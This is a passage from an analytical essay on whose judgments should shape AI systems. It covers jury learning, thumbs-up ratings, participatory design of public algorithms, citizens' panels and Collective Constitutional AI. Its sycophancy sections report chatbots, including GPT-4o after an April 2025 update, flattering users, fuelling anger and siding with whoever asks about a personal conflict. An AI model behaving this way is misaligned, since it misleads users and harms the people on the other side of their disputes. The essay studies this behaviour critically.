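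Modeling individuals has an advantage over assigning one opinion to each group. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted an existing filter's threshold for each person, accuracy improved by 86 percent on average, compared with only 22 percent when they adjusted it for each demographic group. How a rater has rated other comments evidently predicts her judgments much better than whether she is gay or religious.

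However, the jurors in jury learning are only predictions, so the two who recognize the threatening phrase can't explain it to the others, as they could on a real jury. The predictions will also be poor for groups with few raters in the data, which are often the groups that majority vote overrides. Most importantly, developers choose whose labels count, and the method gives them no standard for deciding whose should. A company that wanted to remove fewer comments could choose a tolerant jury and call the result representative.

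### The user as an interested party

Chatbot companies also get ratings from their users, at almost no cost. Users can click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under an answer, and a company can show two versions of a model to different users and see which version they like better. For many questions, users are excellent judges. For example, someone who asks why a spreadsheet formula doesn't work will soon know whether the answer was right.

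But if she asks whether she was right to walk out on her sister, she is a party to the dispute, and an answer that takes her side may please her whether or not it is fair. The study of the online work qualification found an effect of outcome favorability: people rated an algorithm as less fair when it gave them a failing result. When people rate personal advice, the answer they are rating is itself the favorable or unfavorable outcome.

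OpenAI gave such ratings too much weight when it updated GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. In *expanding on sycophancy*, OpenAI admitted that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, or excessively flattering or agreeable. Besides praising users, the model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI soon withdrew the update.

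OpenAI had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It still considers the signal often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes this and other changes, including one to the model's memory, together weakened its main reward signal. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A click records how a user felt about an answer within seconds of reading it, so it can't show whether she regretted following the advice a week later.

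Good ratings in trials with a small number of users also persuaded OpenAI to release the model, although some of the testers who tried it first thought it seemed slightly "off". OpenAI had told them to look at tone and style but had not told them to look for flattery, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news summary of the case. The testers had no quarrel or worry of their own for the model to soothe, which may be why some of them noticed the problem.

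This account comes from OpenAI, which calls its analysis an early assessment. The company made several changes at once and says only that each may have contributed, so the case can't show how much flattery the clicks alone caused. Flattery also existed before this update. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that collections of human preferences that developers use for training also tended to reward flattering answers.

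### Comparing chatbots with outsiders' verdicts

Flattery is hard to measure when people ask about a quarrel, because there is no answer to look up. Cheng and her colleagues therefore compared chatbots with outsiders on the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", where people describe a conflict from their own life and strangers vote on whether they were in the wrong. One person had left bags of trash hanging from a tree in a park that had no bins. Forum users replied that the park expects visitors to take their trash home, and that bins attract vermin. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

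Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models on 2,000 posts by people whom the forum's users had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models endorsed the poster's actions in 51 percent of cases. The forum's rate was 0 percent because the researchers had selected only posts with a verdict against the poster.

They also report that models affirmed users "49% more often" than people did across all their tests. This seems to be an average of gaps in percentage points, because people never affirmed the user on the forum posts and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. The gaps were 51 points on the forum posts, 48 on general requests for advice and 47 on statements describing harmful acts such as lying or forging a signature. On general advice, people endorsed the user's action 39 percent of the time,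 so the models' rate would have been about 87 percent.

The strangers on the forum are spectators with limited information, since they read only the author's side of the story. According to the earlier paper, the recorded verdict comes from the top comment, not a full count of opinions. The strangers may also share the values of a particular online community. Cheng and colleagues got similar results when they used paid online workers as the standard, so the forum's peculiarities are less likely to explain the gap. Both groups could still be wrong about an individual quarrel.

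The same researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined being the person the forum had blamed, without knowing about the verdict, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized that person's actions. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot set up to be either flattering or critical. The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were, on seven-point scales, after a flattering reply than after a critical one.

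| Conflict | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined, first experiment | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined, second experiment | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Their own, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest when people discussed their own lives. They already knew the other person and had probably made up their minds, so a single conversation was less able to change their views. The experiments also differed in other ways, such as using a live chat instead of a single fixed reply. Still, a one-point effect on how people judge a real quarrel is large for eight exchanges with a chatbot.

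Whether flattery moved them is less certain. The experiments had no neutral group, because people tended to read a reply meant to be neutral as support, so part of the difference may come from critical replies making people doubt themselves. In the live chats, no outsiders had judged the conflicts, so the critical chatbot may have misled some participants who were in the right. The experiment shows that chatbots can push people toward or away from apologizing, but it can't show how many participants owed an apology.

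The participants' opinions of the chatbots help explain what happened to GPT-4o. People who discussed their own conflicts rated the flattering chatbot's answers 0.46 points higher in quality than the other chatbot's, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again, even though it made people less willing to apologize. A company that trained on those ratings would teach its model to take the user's side.

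Many participants nevertheless described the flattering chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In the second experiment, flattery had a stronger effect on people who considered its source objective. Participants trusted the source less when told it was an AI rather than a person, but this made no detectable difference to how far the reply swayed them. Frazer recommended that people in a dispute consult an impartial outsider, and many of these participants thought they had done so. But if users' approval has shaped a chatbot, its advice partly reflects what people in a dispute want to hear.

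### The person on the other side of the quarrel

The sister who was left sitting in the restaurant also has an interest in what the chatbot advises, but she didn't ask the question and won't rate the answer. In the terms used earlier, she is a bystander. If the user decides not to apologize to her, the ratings won't reflect how that affects her.

Cheng and colleagues found that flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. When participants then wrote to the other person, 75 percent apologized or admitted some fault after a critical reply, compared with 50 percent after a flattering one.

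A test can include the other party by presenting the same conflict from both sides. Klem and Peters (2026) did this with 1,000 pairs of stories in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*. In one story, a 15-year-old was angry that their mother had gone out for drinks without making dinner. In its counterpart, the mother asked whether she had been wrong to take a much-needed evening with coworkers. The models had to say whether the person asking was at fault. A model that answered "not at fault" to both stories counted as siding with whoever was asking.

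This test doesn't need outsiders to decide who was right, because it only checks whether the verdict changes with the speaker. But it can be too strict, because the models had only two answers to choose from. A model that treated the dinner as a misunderstanding with nobody to blame would also have failed.

Klem and Peters also examined whether ordinary users get more flattery than researchers see. Most studies question models through an interface for software developers, which lacks the instructions and features that companies add to their consumer apps. The table shows how often four models' answers counted as flattering in the developer interface and in the apps. The figures combine the paired stories with three other measures, such as softening criticism and accepting the user's description of events.

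| Model | Consumer app | Developer connection |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.5% | 68.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 47.1% |

Three of the four models flattered people more in the app than through the developer connection. The pooled figures probably overstate the harm, because softening a criticism can also be polite. On the paired stories alone, ChatGPT excused both sides 24 percentage points more often in the app, while DeepSeek did so in 43 percent of pairs in the app and 82 percent through the developer connection. Klem and Peters could not tell which features caused these differences. They suggest that Chinese norms of social harmony may partly explain DeepSeek's result, but this is a guess, and they would also need to explain why DeepSeek excused both sides so much more often without the app.

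More obvious flattery seems to have declined. Klem and Peters describe a study by Kirgis and colleagues that scored long conversations for open praise of the user, with a maximum score of 3. GPT-4o averaged 1.66 in the ChatGPT app, and its successor GPT-5 averaged 0.78. Users and journalists could easily spot gushing praise and complain about it. A chatbot that calmly excuses both the mother and the teenager is harder to catch, because each of them sees only one of the two answers.

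Developers can catch it by running paired stories before they release a model, or by showing both versions to their raters. In ordinary use, though, the chatbot has only the user's account. It could ask how the mother would describe the evening, but the teenager would both answer that question and rate the chatbot's reply.

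## Participatory design with the people an AI system affects

When a teenager tells a chatbot a story about their mother, she could correct it, but nobody asks her to rate the chatbot's answer. Raters can also only compare answers the chatbot has already given. Participatory design involves affected people earlier, when they can help decide what a system is for, which information it uses and how it weighs that information. Some conclude that nobody should build the system.

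### From Scandinavian workplaces to public services

Participatory design began in Scandinavia, where researchers wanted workers to have more power over the technology they used on the job. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) dates it to the 1960s, while *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (Stapleton, Lee and colleagues, 2022) puts its start around the 1970s. Pelle Ehn, one of the founders, wrote that they had deliberately sided with workers and their organizations. The founders wanted designers and users to share control of a technology. As the method spread to healthcare, robotics and other fields, it moved away from these political roots.

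In 1969 Sherry Arnstein described the degrees to which officials can share control with residents as a ladder with eight rungs. At the bottom, officials manipulate residents. Around the middle, they inform and consult residents but remain free to ignore what they hear. Near the top, residents negotiate as partners or run the program themselves. A bank that asked applicants about the layout of its online form would be around the middle, and one that let them veto the use of home addresses would be close to the top.

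### How 23 participants built a food charity's algorithm

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, has volunteers drive surplus food from shops and canteens to organizations such as food pantries and shelters. Staff dispatchers used to choose a recipient for each donation, and on a busy day one dispatcher might handle more than 100. They often picked whichever organization came to mind, so a fifth of the organizations received 70 percent of the donations. The charity wanted an algorithm to recommend recipients, but its staff were unsure how to balance need against distance. Many donors are in wealthier areas, so sending food where people need it most can mean longer drives for volunteers.

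Lee and colleagues worked for a year with three staff members, eight people from recipient organizations, six volunteers (one of these was a couple who took part together) and six donors. Each participant first judged 40 to 50 random pairs of possible recipients. The recipients differed in factors such as travel time, local poverty and how long ago they had last received food. A program then estimated how much weight the person gave to each factor. It scored a recipient by multiplying each factor by its weight and adding up the results:

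score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

Here the *x*'s describe the recipient and the *w*'s are the person's weights. The model predicts that the person will usually choose the recipient with the higher score, allowing for some random variation.

Fifteen participants also wrote a scoring rule by hand. They saw how well their rule and the model learned from their comparisons predicted their answers to 50 new comparisons, then picked the one that better represented their beliefs. Ten chose the model and five chose their own rule.

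The two methods could produce different norms from the same person. One staff member's handwritten rule favored poor areas, but the comparisons made her think about daily operations, where she cared more about travel time. She chose the learned model. The director of a shelter and food pantry chose his own rule, although it predicted 76 percent of his answers and the learned model predicted 90 percent. He thought that a policy should follow from principles, not from reactions to individual cases. Neither choice is obviously wrong, but a developer who collects only comparisons, as chatbot companies often do, doesn't learn which version the raters would endorse.

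### How the models voted

For each new donation, every participant's model ranks the possible recipients, and a program combines the rankings by the Borda rule. With three recipients, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a last place none. Suppose one model ranks them A, B, C and another ranks them B, C, A. Then B wins with three points, ahead of A with two and C with one. A dispatcher sees the top twelve recipients and makes the final decision.

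The participants also said how much influence each group should have. Their average answers set the shares of the vote, which the researchers divided evenly within each group:

| Group | Participants | Share of the vote | Share per participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity staff | 3 | 46% | 15.3% |
| Recipient organizations | 8 | 24% | 3.0% |
| Volunteers | 6 | 19% | 3.2% |
| Donors | 6 | 11% | 1.8% |

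One staff member therefore counted for as much as five people from recipient organizations. Of the 15 participants who gave weights, 13 ranked the staff highest, because the staff run the service and know the most about it. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would distribute power according to people's stakes. By that standard the result looks strange, because the people who eat the food probably have the most at stake and had no vote. Lee and colleagues left them out because they generally knew nothing about how the food reached them and the charity had no contact details for them. Staff of the recipient organizations spoke for them.

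The researchers ran the algorithm on 1,760 donations from 2018 and compared its choices with the dispatchers'. *WeBuildAI* reports these results:

| Measure | Dispatchers | Participants' algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Donations going to the half of organizations that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Gini index (0 if all receive the same, 100 if one receives everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Most donations to any one organization | 59 | 20 |
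| Median poverty rate where the food went | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm spread the food more evenly and sent more of it to poor areas, without longer drives. It is less clear how much of this was due to participation. Choosing recipients at random lowered the Gini index even further, to 32, so almost any method that did not depend on a dispatcher's memory would have spread the food more evenly. The shift toward poorer areas came from the participants' weights, but strangers might have chosen similar ones. The researchers did not test an algorithm designed by strangers or by the three staff members alone. The results also come from a simulation, in which no volunteer could turn down a drive.

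Participation corrected a mistake that outsiders could not have. The staff had assumed volunteers cared mainly about short drives, but some volunteers' models gave the recipients' needs as much weight as travel time. One staff member realized she had probably been hearing only from the volunteers who complained.

The same kind of vote can also use spectators' judgments. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) describes an earlier version that was trained on Moral Machine data and used votes to decide car-crash dilemmas. Some of its developers later helped apply the approach to the food charity. In both versions, participants can influence only how the algorithm ranks the options. A pantry worker who thought hungry families needed higher wages more than surplus bread could not have expressed that in her model.

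### Whether to score families at all

Child-welfare agencies have faced objections of this more basic kind. In August 2016 Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, began using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. When someone calls a hotline to report suspected abuse or neglect, the tool uses government records to score the risk to the child. Hotline staff consider the score when deciding whether to investigate.

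Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, interviewed 12 people about a similar tool, using artificial case data. Eight were social work students, five of them with job experience. The other four were parents the researchers found through social media and parent groups, not because an agency had investigated them. The participants judged 14 pairs of cases and all agreed on only one. They also considered three mathematical definitions of fairness. Two-thirds of the answers supported the most popular one, which requires the tool to make errors at the same rate for different groups, such as families of different races.

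The interviews showed that people had answered different questions. Some thought the researchers were asking whether equal error rates would be enough to make the tool fair, others whether fairness required them, and others whether someone should force the tool to meet this standard. Two people in the last group said no because that could make the tool less accurate for one group. A tick-box survey would have counted these answers together. It would also have missed a point made by a student with job experience, that fewer adults see children under five because they are not yet at school, so a lower rate of reports does not mean that they suffer less abuse.

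Stapleton and colleagues, some of whom had worked on those interviews, asked whether agencies should use such tools at all. They held seven online workshops with 35 people. Fourteen were parents affected by the child-welfare system and 20 had worked or trained in the field, with some overlap. Of the 32 who answered a survey, 19 disagreed that current tools would improve outcomes, five agreed and eight were neutral.

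Many participants feared the tools would subject more families to investigation without helping them. One mother had called a domestic violence hotline for help, and the agency investigated her and took her child. She expected parents would now have to fight a computer system as well as the agency. Caseworkers worried about taking the blame if they overrode a high score and a child died.

Participants also suggested other uses for the data. The head of a private agency, who had grown up in foster care, argued that six past cases on a family's record meant six times when the system had failed to help. On this view, the records measure the system's performance better than the parents'. Others wanted software that would advise teachers and other people legally required to report abuse on when *not* to report. Some wanted smaller caseloads or direct payments to families instead of new technology.

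Opinions did not divide neatly by role. At the end of one workshop, all four participants, who worked in the field, favored abolishing the child-welfare system. Several parents who had criticized it harshly wanted to shrink and reform it instead.

Stapleton and colleagues conclude that agencies should not use these predictive tools, but their evidence is too weak to settle the question. They recruited participants through personal contacts and an organization for affected parents, which probably attracted people with strong complaints. Parents who have faced an investigation also have a motive to oppose a tool that might trigger another. The children these tools are meant to protect could not take part, and few former foster children did. The participants' objections still deserve an answer, because researchers can check whether a tool increases investigations regardless of who raised the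 concern.

### Comic strips about a housing score

In *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI Used in Homeless Services*, Kuo, Jones and colleagues (2023) studied an algorithm that an American county had used for more than two years to ration housing. There were homes for fewer than half of the people who needed one. The algorithm predicts how likely it is that an applicant who remains homeless will, in the next year, visit an emergency room more than four times, have a psychiatric hospital stay paid for by Medicaid (public insurance for people on low incomes), or be booked into jail. The resulting score, from 1 to 10, determines the applicant's place on the waiting lists.

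The county preferred government records to its old questionnaire because applicants' answers could be inaccurate and it worried that the questions would retraumatize people. The questionnaire asked, for example, whether applicants had exchanged sex for money.

The researchers met individually with county workers, staff of outside service providers, and people who were or had been homeless. They used comic strips because many homeless people have difficulty reading. Each of the eight strips introduced one step in building the algorithm, such as choosing its goal or its data, and ended with a blank panel for the participant's own idea. The researcher revealed what the county had done only after the participant had given an idea. The researchers also passed anonymous suggestions from one group to another, so a homeless participant could respond to a county worker's idea without facing the worker.

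Participants with no knowledge of AI criticized the algorithm's overall goal as well as its data, design and use. An ordinary survey might ask how many places an extra emergency room visit should move someone up the list, which assumes that hospital visits are a good measure of need. A woman who sleeps in her car and avoids both hospitals and the police might be in great danger but have almost no record of it. The county lets workers use a different assessment when a score seems wrong, but someone has to notice the problem first.

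According to Kuo and colleagues, voting methods such as the food charity's produce answers that programmers can use directly, but may leave participants no chance to ask whether the algorithm addresses the right problem. The crash dilemmas and kidney comparisons have the same limit. A respondent who objects to the whole exercise must either pick an option anyway or leave, and the data will not show why she left.

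### Finding faults and counting opinions

Small studies are better for finding faults than for measuring opinion. If one affected person in ten has run into a particular fault, a random group of 12 has about a 72 percent chance of including at least one such person, and a random group of 35 has about a 97 percent chance. Real participants are not a random sample, and they can report the fault only if the researcher lets them talk about it. But one credible account is enough to justify checking, while a thousand outsiders may never mention a problem that none of them has had.

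The same small samples are poor evidence of how common a view is. The fact that 19 people doubted the child-welfare tools does not show that 59 percent of investigated parents do. These studies also cannot show that affected people judge differently from spectators, because none of them asked outsiders the same questions. A stranger who learned that a jail booking could help someone get housing might object as strongly as a homeless person would. Researchers could test this by showing both groups the same comic strips.

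### Participation as cover

Critics worry that organizations will use workshops to make a decision look democratic after they have already made it. Stapleton and colleagues call this "participationwashing", a charge closely associated with *Participation is not a design fix for machine learning*, a 2020 paper by Mona Sloane and colleagues. Data & Society's *Participation, Agency, and Algorithmic Accountability* warns that organizations may ignore public input, misuse it or treat it as permission for a bad outcome. One participant in the child-welfare workshops suspected that the tools' inventors were running the study to learn what skeptics would say and prepare their replies.

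The county's records give some support to such suspicions. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) examined official documents about the Allegheny tool, which describe early meetings with "key external stakeholders". The stakeholders were agency staff and leaders, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. The paper also found no official document that treated the concerns affected families had voiced to researchers as input to the design, even to reject them.

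Participation is also work, and it is often badly paid. The food charity's participants received $10 an hour for sessions spread over a year, and 8 of the 23 dropped out after the first few sessions because their schedules or jobs changed. People with insecure jobs are probably the first to leave, which makes the remaining group less typical. *The Right to AI* adds that people may tire of repeated consultations if these produce no results.

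Organizers can also influence the result by choosing whom to invite. The charity's participants answered an email from its staff, and all but one were white. Lee and colleagues reply that elections and public meetings also depend on who chooses to turn up. The comparison is imperfect because every eligible voter can vote, while the charity's clients never received the email. Lee and colleagues planned to recruit more widely and include clients in later work.

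The most difficult problem is power. Researchers who work with an agency may be able to change its tool, but the agency has usually decided to have one before they arrive. Stapleton and colleagues worked independently, so they could ask anything, but they admit that agencies have no reason to listen to them. A defender of working with agencies can fairly say that a somewhat better tool helps families now, even if those families never had a chance to reject it. Stapleton and colleagues suggest that researchers stay independent and ally with groups of parents and workers who can put pressure on an agency.

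Some remedies give affected people power that does not depend on being invited to participate. Participants in the workshops wanted strict rules on how agencies may use data, and Stapleton and colleagues point to a model law under which elected representatives must approve surveillance technologies. Krafft, Young and colleagues (2021) developed a toolkit that helps community advocates question the algorithms governments use. *Power to the People?* (2022) describes Turkopticon, which workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk use to rate their employers. As a simpler remedy, organizers could say beforehand which decisions are still open, and afterwards publish each objection with their response.

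People can contribute to an AI system without having any control over it. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) describes AI systems assembled from models that different people contributed. It argues that contributors have a legitimate claim to a say in how such a system is used, but acknowledges that its own systems were assembled and run centrally, without any collective governance.

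### When someone else can speak for the affected

Many developers want to involve affected people but lack the time, money or access. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarizing the research behind *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, reports that these developers often use stand-ins, either other people or algorithms.

de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, chose human stand-ins deliberately. They studied a Dutch city's public register of its algorithms, and in particular a program called Avola, which applies the written benefit rules and advises caseworkers on who is eligible. The eight participants were four municipal staff, two people from the ombudsman's office, which handles complaints against the city, and two from civil society organizations. No benefit applicants took part. De Troya and colleagues argue that people may know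 very well that a system has harmed them but need legal or technical help to make their case, and that such intermediaries already provide it.

In workshops, six of the participants marked up maps showing who controls Avola and how a citizen can challenge a decision. The civil society staff noticed that the register listed two risk assessments but not their findings. The researchers obtained one of them from the city. It gave no error rate for Avola and described the errors as too marginal to quantify. An applicant who had wrongly lost her benefits would probably not have known to ask for that document.

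The ombudsman's staff contributed least to the maps because, they explained, they care more about what happens to a citizen than about how a system works. One of them observed that the map showed only one human connection, between the citizen and the caseworker. The staff, who were standing in for applicants, found a gap that applicants might have missed and recognized that a map could not convey what applicants go through.

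Goodin's test for a guardian is useful for judging stand-ins. They must know the other person's interests and be willing to act on them. An ombudsman does fairly well on both counts, though he hears only from people who complain. Pantry staff know what their clients need, but their organizations compete for the same donations. Caseworkers may understand families well, but their job includes investigating them, so they are a poor choice as the families' only voice. One child-welfare worker in Stapleton's workshops said that many white colleagues knew nothing of the suffering of the people they served.

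How well a stand-in can speak for affected people also depends on the question. She can often judge whether a complaints procedure works, because that takes experience of many cases. She is less qualified to say whether applicants should accept being scored at all. She can report what they have told her, but they have not authorized her to consent for them.

This problem is sharper when algorithms stand in for people. Tantalaki and colleagues call their ECHO framework participatory, though part of its input consists of a language model's assessments of which harms might follow from short invented scenarios. They acknowledge that their method cannot rely on language models alone, because these do not capture people's lived experience. When a language model is used to predict how a patient would react, no patient has checked the prediction. The food charity's models were stand-ins too, but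 each participant had supplied the judgments behind the model that voted on her behalf, and 15 of the 23 had also tested their models and chosen which version to use.

### Refusing a system

*Power to the People?* notes that abstaining can be a form of participation. Refusal is most effective when people organize. In St. Paul, Minnesota, parents and teachers blocked an algorithm that would have predicted which children were likely to end up in the juvenile justice system. After a public backlash, officials in Boston dropped a program for setting school hours. Cheng and colleagues recount that its designers had tried to save on buses and improve racial equity, but overlooked families with children at several schools. The new hours would have been hardest on poorer parents, who often cannot change their shifts.

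Both groups succeeded through public opposition, not because a designer had asked for their views. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, a study of why organizations abandon AI projects, Chappidi and Singh (2026) distinguish stakeholder feedback that is invited from feedback imposed through resistance. They count both as one of six kinds of reason, alongside ethical concerns, technical difficulties, limited resources, legal worries and changes within the organization. Their review of real cases found that projects often end for reasons unrelated to ethics, such as poor data or customers losing interest.

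This makes it hard to tell from a project's abandonment whether anyone listened to the people it would have affected. It also suggests that people who object to a system, such as parents who think a risk score is unjust, may get further if they also show that the agency's records are too unreliable to support it. Officials who reject the argument about injustice may still have to answer the one about the records.

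## Citizens' panels, stakeholder forums and public input to chatbot rules

Refusing an AI system works best when one agency wants to use it in one place. A chatbot with users in every country is harder to refuse, and its developer will give it some set of rules even if people object. Some developers have asked the public what those rules should be, borrowing ideas from deliberative democracy. Supporters of deliberative democracy hold that a political decision gets its legitimacy from a fair exchange of reasons among citizens, as in Habermas's account of discourse, and that counting their existing opinions is not enough.

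### Two ways to fill a room

Suppose the bank's town wants some residents to deliberate about scoring by home address. An organizer can pick people by lottery, adjusting the draw until the group resembles the town in age, sex and income. Citizens' juries are chosen this way. One or two dozen people hear witnesses, often for several days, then discuss the evidence and give a verdict. The organizer could instead invite organizations with an interest in the outcome, such as the bankers' association, a tenants' union and a debt advice center, to send one delegate each. Political scientists call the lottery group a nonpartisan forum and the meeting of delegates a partisan one, where "partisan" means having a side in the dispute.

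Choosing members by lottery produces something close to a panel of spectators, while inviting them produces a panel of stakeholders or their representatives. These matches are only approximate, because a lottery may pick someone the bank refused a loan last month, and the delegate who speaks for applicants may never have needed one.

In *Turning up the Heat*, Hendriks, Dryzek and Hunold (2007) compared nonpartisan and partisan forums using cases from Germany. Nonpartisan forums did well on deliberative capacity, which is roughly how well participants listen to arguments and weigh them, but they could fall short in influencing policy and in persuading outsiders that their conclusions were legitimate. Partisan forums could also have serious problems with both, even though they include the organizations that could block a policy.

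People without a side might deliberate better because they are freer to change their minds. A juror who changes her mind about home addresses answers to nobody, whereas the tenants' union delegate has to explain any concession to the union's members. But those members also give the delegate some influence, because a bank can ignore 20 strangers more safely than it can ignore a union that knows how to get press coverage.

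The political scientist James Fishkin developed a method of polling random samples before and after they deliberate. He argues in Cato Unbound's *Partisanship and Deliberation* (2009) that where many citizens are partisans, a forum that excludes them is unrepresentative and loses their passion and well-developed arguments. A lottery doesn't exclude partisans, but it may not pick the ones who can argue best. Citizens' juries usually deal with this by calling such advocates as witnesses.

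### Letting the disadvantaged talk first

A jury chosen by lottery to represent a town also reproduces the town's inequalities. If one resident in ten lives by the river, a jury of 20 will have about two riverside members, and about one jury in eight will have none if the draw is purely random. Two riverside members would need courage to tell 18 neighbors that the town is prejudiced against people who live by the river.

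In *Deliberative Democracy and Inequality* (2009), Karpowitz, Raphael and Hammond argue that organizers should also let disadvantaged people deliberate in groups of their own, called enclaves. Riverside applicants who compared their refusal letters in an enclave would enter the wider discussion with a shared argument, much as standpoint theorists would hope.

In a case study by Karpowitz and his coauthors, disadvantaged people deliberating among themselves considered a range of viewpoints and gained knowledge and confidence, as people do in mixed groups. So enclaves of like-minded people need not push their members toward extreme views, which is the usual worry about them, though a case study can't show how often they do.

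### Lafont's objection

In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), the philosopher Cristina Lafont raises a problem for panels of every kind. A jury chosen by lottery starts out with views much like the town's. Its members then spend days hearing evidence and change their minds, as intended, so their views no longer match the town's. If the council adopts their verdict, it requires what Lafont calls blind deference from everyone else, who must live under a rule they may reject without having heard the arguments for it.

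If the jury votes 12 to 8 to allow the use of home addresses, a resident who wasn't there can't tell how she would have voted after hearing the evidence. This weakens the defense, which some might argue, that the other residents would have agreed if they had been there. She also didn't choose the jurors and can't vote them out.

People accept the verdicts of criminal juries, but those juries apply laws that an elected legislature made. A panel that writes rules for a chatbot has no such law to rely on, and neither does the company that convened it. Lafont's objection therefore applies at least as strongly to AI developers as to governments. It doesn't show that a company should decide alone, because users would then defer to the company instead. Lafont would use panels to challenge decisions and start public debates, without giving them binding power. A panel that only advises avoids her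 objection, but the company can ignore its advice.

### What juries have said about AI

Van der Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, held two citizens' juries in Britain, each with 18 members of the public who met for five days. The jurors had to choose between AI systems that were more accurate and ones that explained their decisions better. They preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients. For screening job applicants and dealing with offenders, they thought explanations mattered at least as much as accuracy, partly because an explanation helps a person do better next time and others notice bias.

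A survey that asked only whether AI should explain its decisions would probably have missed this distinction. The organizers selected jurors to represent the general public, so the verdicts don't show whether stroke patients or rejected applicants would make the same distinction. A rejected applicant might well want an explanation even more than the jurors did. A patient with a rare condition might also want one if she had reason to think the system's overall accuracy didn't apply to her.

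In October 2023, Meta ran a larger exercise with Fishkin's laboratory at Stanford, in which about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should behave. A majority in each country accepted chatbots that act like humans, as long as users know they are dealing with a chatbot. Meta, too, had recruited its participants as members of the public.

### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

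The first widely used standards for chatbots came from developers' own staff. *Desired behaviors* traces the idea that a model should be helpful, honest and harmless back to a 2021 paper by Anthropic researchers, who chose the three words partly because they were "simple and memorable". OpenAI and DeepMind then adopted the list with small changes.

In 2023, Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project asked the public for principles for a chatbot. They recruited a sample of 1,002 American adults that matched the population in age, gender, income and region (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and can add their own for others to vote on. They had to cast 30 votes before adding a statement. They did not discuss the statements with one another, so the exercise was closer to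 a referendum than to a jury.

The researchers invited only people who had recently read about generative AI and had also talked about it with friends or family. Trials without this filter had drawn more spam. The filter probably improved the answers, but it excluded people who know little about AI even though it affects them, such as job applicants rejected by a program.

Participants cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and requests that a list of principles could not fulfill, such as keeping up with the news, which left 275. They then ranked these by a score meant to protect minorities. Polis sorts participants into groups that vote alike, and here it found two. A statement's score is the share of one group that agrees with it multiplied by the share of the other:

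score = *P*(agree | group A) × *P*(agree | group B)

If 95 percent of the larger group and 40 percent of the smaller group agree with a statement, it scores only 0.38 (0.95 × 0.40), even though three-quarters of all participants might support it. Huang and colleagues kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution for its model Claude. This put the cutoff at about 0.723, so a statement supported by 90 percent of one group and 80 percent of the other would have just missed it, with a score of 0.72.

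*Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the method as a kind of majority rule, which is a little unfair because the score stops the larger opinion group from outvoting the smaller one. But the score protects only groups that show up as voting blocs. If a tenth of each opinion group is disabled, and every disabled participant rejects a statement about disability that everyone else accepts, the statement still scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and goes into the constitution. The people who know most about the subject lose, as they did in the majority vote on a threatening phrase.

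About half of the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's. The organizers had started the voting with 21 statements, seven of them from Anthropic's list, which may have raised the overlap slightly. The public put more weight than Anthropic did on objectivity, impartiality, and making answers easy to understand and accessible to disabled people. It also more often told the model what to do than what to avoid.

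The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. Both did about equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and paid raters found little difference between them in helpfulness or harmlessness. On a test of social stereotypes, the model with the public's constitution showed less bias in all nine categories, especially disability. When someone asked whether the moon landing was faked, this model explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the model with Anthropic's constitution declined to answer.

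These results suggest that the constitution mattered, but Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure whether a model followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had not yet studied how closely such models follow individual principles. Huang and colleagues also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, and a participant who voted for both honesty and kindness could not say which should take priority.

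The exercise led to one change in a commercial product. In its model card for Claude 3 (2024), Anthropic reported adding a principle, drawn from this research, that the model should be understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities.

### Rules from marginalized groups

In *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind consulted people they thought chatbots were especially likely to harm. They recruited 44 Americans from four groups with a history of marginalization: women, Latinos, African Americans and Southeast Asians. Each group had two 90-minute online discussions led by a professional moderator. These were enclaves of the kind Karpowitz and his coauthors recommend, except that the four groups did not hold a joint discussion afterwards.

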